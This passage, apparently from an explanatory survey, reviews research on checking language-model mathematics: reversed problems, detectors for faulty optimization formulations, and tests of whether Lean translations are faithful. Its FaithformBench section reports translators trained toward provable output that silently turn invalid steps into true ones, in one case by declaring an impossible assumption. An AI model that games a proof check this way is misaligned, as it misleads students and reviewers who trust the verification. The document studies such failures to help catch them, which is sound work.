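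A checker can also make a mistake while working backward and reject a right answer. In *REVERSEMATH*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence of how often this might happen, although they were generating new problems rather than checking answers. They took existing problems, hid a number in each, supplied the right answer and had a language model rewrite the result as a natural problem asking for the hidden number. The model also checked that each new problem had a single solution and didn't reveal the number. They then tested 20 open models on both the original and reversed problems.

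On school problems, 15 of the 20 models did worse on the reversed versions. Qwen2.5-32B fell only from 96.4% to 95.6%, but Mixtral-8x7B fell from 57.4% to 42.9%. On problems that combine mathematics with common sense, Nemotron-32B fell from 71.3% to 43.8%. If a model with that accuracy used one reversed question to check a right answer, it would reject the answer more than half of the time. But reversing the problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination raised Gemma3-27B's score from 16.4% to 43.6%.

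Models also sometimes gave the original answer instead of the hidden number. In one case, a model correctly calculated 100 − 101 = −1, then changed the result to 20, the answer to the original problem, on the grounds that a number of feet could not be negative. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models may have memorized the answers to older published problems.

This happened in 1.4% of attempts at the rewritten school problems. The rate was 5.7% when the researchers kept the original wording and added the answer and a question about the hidden number, as FOBAR does. The resulting prompt contains two questions, which may confuse a model, but rewriting the problem can change a condition, as happened in the problem about the class of 50. A checker could rewrite the problem and compare its conditions with the original ones before using the new version.

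Rejecting a right answer does less harm if the solver can go back to the problem and confirm the original answer. But models often change an answer when asked to recheck it. When Xue and colleagues told ChatGPT only to double-check its answers to a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, accuracy fell from 53.3% to 26.3%. Repeated checking can also introduce more errors than it corrects. The first round of feedback from Zhang and colleagues' checker changed 14.5% of the answers to the school problems from wrong to right and 0.5% from right to wrong. In the second round, 0.4% improved and 0.9% got worse.

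## Solvers and proof checkers given the wrong problem

Some programs execute a set-up so reliably that almost every remaining error comes from translating the problem from words into formal terms. An optimization solver takes a goal and a list of constraints and finds the best values the constraints allow. A proof checker takes a formal statement with a proof and confirms that each step follows. Neither program receives the original text, so a person or a language model has to translate it first. The translation is faithful if the formal version means the same as the text.

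Suppose the van's owner has £200 for fuel and wants to make as many trips to the depot as possible. A language model that uses the miles as kilometres gets £31.50 per trip and writes:

maximize *n*, subject to 31.50 × *n* ≤ 200, where *n* is a whole number

The solver returns 6, the best possible answer to the problem it received. But six trips really cost about £304, and the owner can afford only three.

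### How many errors lie in the formulation

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, list 83 ways such a translation can go wrong. Eighteen concern the goal, such as a reversed sign, and 18 concern the variables, such as allowing fractions of a bus. Another 31 concern the constraints, such as "exactly two" becoming "at most two". The last 16 concern the code, such as omitting a constraint that appears in the written formulation. They gave 484 problems to each of 13 language models, and specialists in operations research (the mathematics of planning and allocation) labelled all 6,292 results.

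Some of the stronger models made no mistakes in turning their formulations into code. The specialists found errors in 91 of DeepSeek-V3.2's 484 results and 98 of Qwen3.5-Plus's, and all of these errors were already in the formulation. By contrast, 397 of the 484 programs from Qwen3-4B, a small model, did not match the model's own formulation. Li and colleagues left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because those models would have made too few errors on these problems, although both can still fail on harder ones.

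Researchers usually count a formulation as right if the solver's best value matches the known one. In this collection, 4,788 formulations passed this test, but the specialists found errors in 580 of them, about one in eight. The share with errors ranged from 1.0% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 31.1% for ORLM, a small model trained specially for this work.

For example, suppose the van's depot accepts at most five visits. With a budget of £200, a formulation that omits this limit but is otherwise correct still gives the right answer, three trips. If the owner raises the budget to £400, the formulation gives seven trips instead of five.

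Li and colleagues also built a detector, OptArgus, which gives the goal, variables, constraints and code to separate checkers and merges their findings. It raised no alarm on 85.3% of correct formulations, compared with 48.3% for a single model that checked everything. On 1,266 formulations with one planted error each, its first diagnosis was in the right group 76.7% of the time and was the exact type 40.3% of the time. On the real results, its F1 score was 0.617, compared with 0.521 for the single model, so it still missed many errors or raised false alarms.

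### Judging concrete values instead of formulas

A wrong formulation of an optimization problem can look almost identical to the right one. Software developers would normally write test cases, but good test cases for an optimization problem can be as hard to find as the solution. In *VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026), the solver instead produces test values from the formulation, and a language model judges them against the problem's text.

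One group of tests takes the constraints one at a time. Any constraint can take the form *e* ≤ 0. For the fuel budget, *e* is 31.50 × *n* − 200. The system replaces the constraint with each of three versions in turn and leaves the rest of the formulation unchanged (δ is a small positive number):

- *e* ≤ −δ, which keeps within the limit with a little to spare
- *e* = 0, which is exactly on the limit
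- *e* ≥ δ, which breaks the limit

The solver looks for values that fit each version. The language model then receives those values and the problem text, but not the constraints, and writes a short program that checks whether the text allows the values. If the constraint is right, the program should accept the first two sets and reject the third.

For the van, the first version might produce 6 trips and the third 7. The second produces no answer, because no whole number of trips at £31.50 costs exactly £200. A language model that converts the miles calculates that 6 trips cost £304 and rejects them, which exposes the error. If it also treats the miles as kilometres, it gets £189 for 6 trips and £220.50 for 7. It then accepts 6 trips and rejects 7, so the wrong constraint passes the check.

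Abdul Rahman and colleagues illustrate the method with a company that buys, stores and sells timber. The faulty formulation divides the storage capacity of 200,000 by 10,000, which limits the stock to 20. The solver therefore returns stocks of 19 and 20 as permitted and 21 as forbidden. A language model given the text can easily classify all three correctly as acceptable, so the test on 21 fails.

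The other tests start from the solver's best solution. The system hides one value, and the language model works it out from the text and the remaining values. In the timber problem, the faulty formulation also charges for storing the same stock several times. Given the purchases, sales and stocks, the language model calculates the profit with one storage charge per quarter and gets a different figure from the solver's. Another test hides every value, which amounts to solving the problem again.

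The system scores up to ten candidate formulations in this way and keeps the highest-scoring one. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of problems.

| Method | With GPT-4o | With DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 56.6% | 62.5% |
| SelfDebug, which uses error messages to repair code | 59.1% | 67.9% |
| OptiMUS, a team of specialized agents | 48.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriSimpl | 65.5% | 72.8% |

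SelfDebug probably gained less because a program that solves the wrong problem usually runs without an error message.

### What it means to pass every test

The tests also help identify which answers to doubt. Abdul Rahman and colleagues measured precision, the share of right answers among those that passed every test, and coverage, the share of right answers that passed every test. With GPT-4o, precision averaged 91.5% and coverage averaged 34.2%. The counts below follow from these published percentages.

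| Problem set | Problems | Right overall | Passed every test | Right among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt, simple word problems | 269 | 88.1% | 82 | 76 |
| NLP4LP, from textbooks and lecture notes | 62 | 51.6% | 10 | 9 |
| ComplexOR, longer problems | 17 | 76.5% | 7 | 7 |
| IndustryOR, from industry | 96 | 45.8% | 12 | 10 |

Across all four sets, 102 of the 326 right answers passed every test (31%), compared with 9 of the 118 wrong ones (8%). Passing is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but the method fails to confirm more than two thirds of the right answers. It adds little on the simple problems, where most answers were already right. The figures for the harder sets come from only a few cases.

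Average precision was lower with DeepSeek-R1, at 78.5%, but that average weights every problem set equally, including ComplexOR, where only three answers passed. Pooling all the problems gives about 91% for this model too.

The tests worked better together than separately. With GPT-4o, the constraint tests alone had 75.7% precision and 78.9% coverage, while hiding single values had 77.2% precision and 69.5% coverage. Requiring all the tests is better for avoiding false acceptances, but someone with time to review more answers might prefer the higher coverage of one kind of test.

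### Misreadings that pass every test

Abdul Rahman and colleagues describe two wrong formulations that passed. In the first, a bus service needs 60, 70, 60, 50, 20 and 30 drivers in six successive four-hour periods. Each driver starts at the beginning of a period and works for eight hours, and the problem is to find the smallest number of drivers. Each variable should be the number of drivers who start in a period, but the formulation treated it as the number present, so it allowed drivers to work for only four hours.

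The tests missed this because the language model receives the variable definitions along with the text, so it takes that part of the set-up as given. Whoever draws up the roster from such a solution could assign people to the wrong shifts.

The total in this example, 150 drivers, happens to be right, so comparing it with an answer key would not have revealed the misunderstanding either. Nobody can be on duty in more than one of the second, fourth and sixth periods, so the service needs at least 70 + 50 + 30 = 150 drivers. Starting 60, 10, 50, 0, 20 and 10 drivers in the six periods meets every requirement with exactly that number.

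In the second case, a company makes two dog foods and wants the highest profit. The formulation subtracted processing costs but not the cost of grain and meat, although the text gave their prices. The solver's answer was 50,000 packs of one food and 100,000 of the other. When the language model had to work out the number of packs from the reported profit, it got the same quantities because the inflated profit was consistent with them.

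Hiding the profit exposed the error in one attempt, because the language model subtracted all the costs. In another attempt, the model also left out the grain and meat, so the formulation passed. As in re-solving, the result depended on whether the second reading repeated the first one's omission.

A more general weakness of the method is that it can miss omitted constraints. It creates its constraint tests by altering constraints in the formulation, so if a formulation leaves out the limit of five visits to the depot, no test targets that limit. The language model's check of values for another constraint might still reveal the omission, but only if those values happen to break the missing limit.

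The tests may also miss wrong numbers. In two of the five successes that Abdul Rahman and colleagues present, the language model's explanation uses figures that differ from those in the problem text. One problem gives 40 units of pollution for each motorcycle trip and requires the company to move 300 units of goods, but the explanation uses 2 and 5, which look like small stand-in values. Testing on such values can show that the relations are right, but it can't catch mistakes in copying the real figures.

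### Turning the formulation and its answer back into words

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Opt-Verifier*, use a form of restatement. A language model first summarizes the text as a type of problem, a variant of that type and a list of constraints. Another then writes the formulation from the text and the summary. Two checks follow:

1. In the structure check, a language model describes the formulation in the same terms as the summary, and another compares the two.
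2. In the solution check, a language model explains the solver's answer in words, and another judges whether it makes sense for the original problem.

One of their examples is to find how much water can flow through a network of nine reservoirs. The text gives the capacity of each channel but omits the rule that the water entering an intermediate reservoir must equal the water leaving it. A formulation without this rule fills every channel to capacity. The structure check can detect the omission because the summary identifies the problem as a standard maximum-flow problem, which always includes the rule. The solution check can detect it because inflow and outflow differ at some reservoirs.

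With GPT-4o-mini, a small model, accuracy across five sets of problems rose from 32.7% to 64.3%. OptiMUS reached 50.6%, and OpenAI's o1, a stronger model without these checks, reached 58.1%. Removing either check lowered accuracy on a set of difficult linear problems, from 66.7% with both to 55.2% without the structure check and 53.1% without the solution check.

The next table shows how many errors in formulations written by language models each check found.

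| Error in the formulation | Structure check | Solution check |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | 83% | 95% |
| Constraint | 67% | 79% |
| Goal | 89% | 94% |
| Number taken from the problem | – | 72% |

There is no figure for how well the structure check catches wrong numbers, because it deliberately ignores numbers. For the van, it would describe both the right and the wrong formulation as "the cost per trip times the number of trips must not exceed the budget". The solution check gives "six trips for £200", which looks reasonable unless the reader recalculates the cost.

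The structure check also compares the formulation with the summary rather than the text, so it can miss a misreading that the two share.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TriVAL*, try to stop such mistakes earlier. Their system checks its summary of the problem against the text before writing a formulation, then checks the formulation and finally the code. The summary must list any ambiguous passages that could affect the formulation, along with the reading chosen for each. On 150 new and difficult planning problems, the system reached 87.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2, against 54.7% for the best rival method. With GPT-5.1, the figures were 81.3% and 68.0%.

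Removing all three checks reduced accuracy on the IndustryOR problems by at least 11.1 percentage points. The formulation check contributed the most, between 4.0 and 8.1 points, and the summary check the least, between 1.0 and 4.0. The summary check may contribute least because newer language models seldom misread these texts, or because the checker repeats the misreading, and the figures do not show which. Any answer with the right optimal value was counted as correct, so the correct answers probably include some faulty formulations of the kind that OptArgus found.

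### Proving a different statement

A proof checker gives more certainty than a solver, but only about the formal statement. In Lean, somebody could prove the line

`150 / 100 * 8 * 1.75 * 1.50 = 31.5`

because the equation is true, but £31.50 is still the wrong price for the van's fuel.

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give an example from calculus. The extreme value theorem in their version states that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its limit points, such as the numbers from 0 to 1 with both ends included.) They compare three Lean translations:

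- The faithful translation adds that the set is not empty, which mathematicians usually take for granted. It states that some point *x* in the set has a value at least as high as every other point *y*.
- The second leaves out the condition that the set is not empty. It is false, because an empty set has no point at which a function could reach its maximum.
- The third swaps the order of the two points. It states that for every *y* there is an *x* with a value at least as high. This is trivially true, since *x* can be the same point as *y*.

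Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. Trying to prove them can rule out the second but not the third, which is much easier to prove than the real theorem. Someone who sees a finished proof named "extreme value theorem" could then rely on a result that the proof does not establish.

Mohammad and Sheikh assembled more than 2,100 pairs of texts and Lean statements to compare ways of detecting such errors, and altered many of the statements by fixed rules. The table gives the share of altered statements that each check detected while raising false alarms on at most about 3% of the faithful ones.

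| Check | Detected |
|---|---|
| Whether Lean accepts the statement as well formed | 11.4% |
| Whether a program can prove the statement | 41.2% |
| Translating the statement back into words and comparing | 58.9% |
| Asking a language model whether text and statement match | 63.3% |
| Comparing what follows from the text and from the statement | 89.6% |

The last row is the paper's own method. A language model reads the text and writes some statements that should follow from it and others that should imply it. Lean then tests whether the first group follows from the translation and whether the second group implies it. For the extreme value theorem, a statement in the first group might be that a particular continuous function has a maximum between 0 and 1. That follows quickly from the faithful translation, but the trivial translation doesn't help prove it.

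Under Mohammad and Sheikh's definition, the trivial version of the extreme value theorem is faithful. They define faithfulness as provable equivalence to the translations that competent mathematicians would accept, but a proved theorem follows from any statement, so any two proved theorems are equivalent in this sense. Their method can still distinguish the trivial version from an accepted translation in practice, because each proof attempt gets only 30 seconds and a few standard techniques. It therefore measures whether one statement follows easily from another, which is a useful sign of shared meaning but weaker than the definition suggests.

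One of their own examples shows another limit. In the original text, if a structure-preserving map between groups sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two different elements to the same place. The translation replaced groups, algebraic structures in which every element has an inverse, with monoids, in which some elements may not, and the method accepted it. Mohammad and Sheikh treat this as a difference of convention that leaves the consequences unchanged.

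The monoid version is false. For example, the map that adds the two members of a pair of non-negative whole numbers sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. A separate check on the types of object in the statement did flag the change.

Type errors were also the hardest to detect in the main test. The method detected 66% of the errors in which a statement used the wrong type of object, compared with more than 90% of those in the other three categories. A language model judging the match directly detected 42% of the type errors.

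The method was also tested on 384 language-model translations that had not been deliberately altered. Its agreement with experts was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, close to the 0.81 between the experts themselves and above the language-model judge's 0.58. When Mohammad and Sheikh used the method to choose among four translations and request repairs, the share of unfaithful translations fell from 19.4% to 10.3%.

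### Translations that turn wrong steps into true statements

Translating a theorem differs from translating the working of someone who may have made a mistake. A faithful translation of a false step has to be false as well. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, distinguish three failures, apart from cases where the translator produces no usable statement. In error induction, a valid step becomes a false statement. In silent correction, an invalid step becomes a true one. In semantic drift, the translation is true or false as it should be, but it has a different meaning. The van can illustrate all three:

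| Step in words | Formal statement | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| "150 miles at 8 litres per 100 km takes about 19.31 litres" (valid) | 150 × 1.609344 ÷ 100 × 8 = 19.31 (false, since the exact value is 19.312128) | Error induction |
| "150 miles at 8 litres per 100 km takes 12 litres" (invalid) | 150 ÷ 100 × 8 = 12 (true) | Silent correction |
| "150 miles at 8 litres per 100 km takes about 19.31 litres" (valid) | 8 × 12.5 = 100 (true) | Semantic drift |

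In the second row, the translator may not have tried to correct anything, since leaving out the unit was enough to turn a false claim into a true equation.

Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from ProcessBench solutions that experts had marked as error-free. A language model changed each step slightly to make it invalid, and three other models judged that this had worked in 97.8% of cases. Eight systems translated both versions of each step into Lean, and a proving program tried to prove or refute each translation. Refuting the translation of a valid step indicates that the translation introduced an error (error induction), while proving the translation of an invalid step indicates that the translation removed one (silent correction).

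The four systems trained specifically to translate into Lean often silently corrected invalid steps. Of the four, Goedel preserved valid steps best, but it also had the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder problem sets. Cornish and colleagues think silent correction is probably a side effect of training, since developers train such systems to produce Lean statements that a program can prove. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus, which had no such special training, silently corrected fewer steps.

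Sometimes a translator makes a false step provable by making its assumption impossible to satisfy. In one example, a step assumed that 3 to the power *x* equals 5, and the altered version replaced a correct 45 with 51. Kimina, one of the specially trained systems, treated *x* as a real number in the original step but declared it a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies the assumption, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

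These tests do not require a person to write a correct translation of each step, and a failure they detect is very likely real. But they give only a lower limit on the number of unfaithful translations. A translator that turned every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid step into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score. The proving program also fails to decide some statements, and the tests do not count errors in those.

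### Showing the translation to the person who wrote the text

Silent correction is especially harmful in teaching. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for undergraduates who want to check their proofs without learning Lean. A student types or photographs a proof in ordinary language, language models translate it into Lean, and the system reports the result of the check in ordinary language. If the translation repairs a flawed step, Lean accepts a proof that the student did not write, and the student does not learn of the mistake.

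LeanSide therefore lets students inspect how it has interpreted their work. Clicking on a step displays its Lean translation in words, and the system highlights any ambiguous references along with its tentative interpretation of them. Students can check this restatement against what they meant, since they wrote the original. But a student who believes a flawed step is right may not notice if the translation has repaired it.

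The system marks a claim green if Lean verifies it and yellow if not. It always marks assumptions green, because students are free to introduce them. If a student assumed in a proof about the van that the depot was 150 kilometres away, that line and every correct calculation that followed from it could be green.
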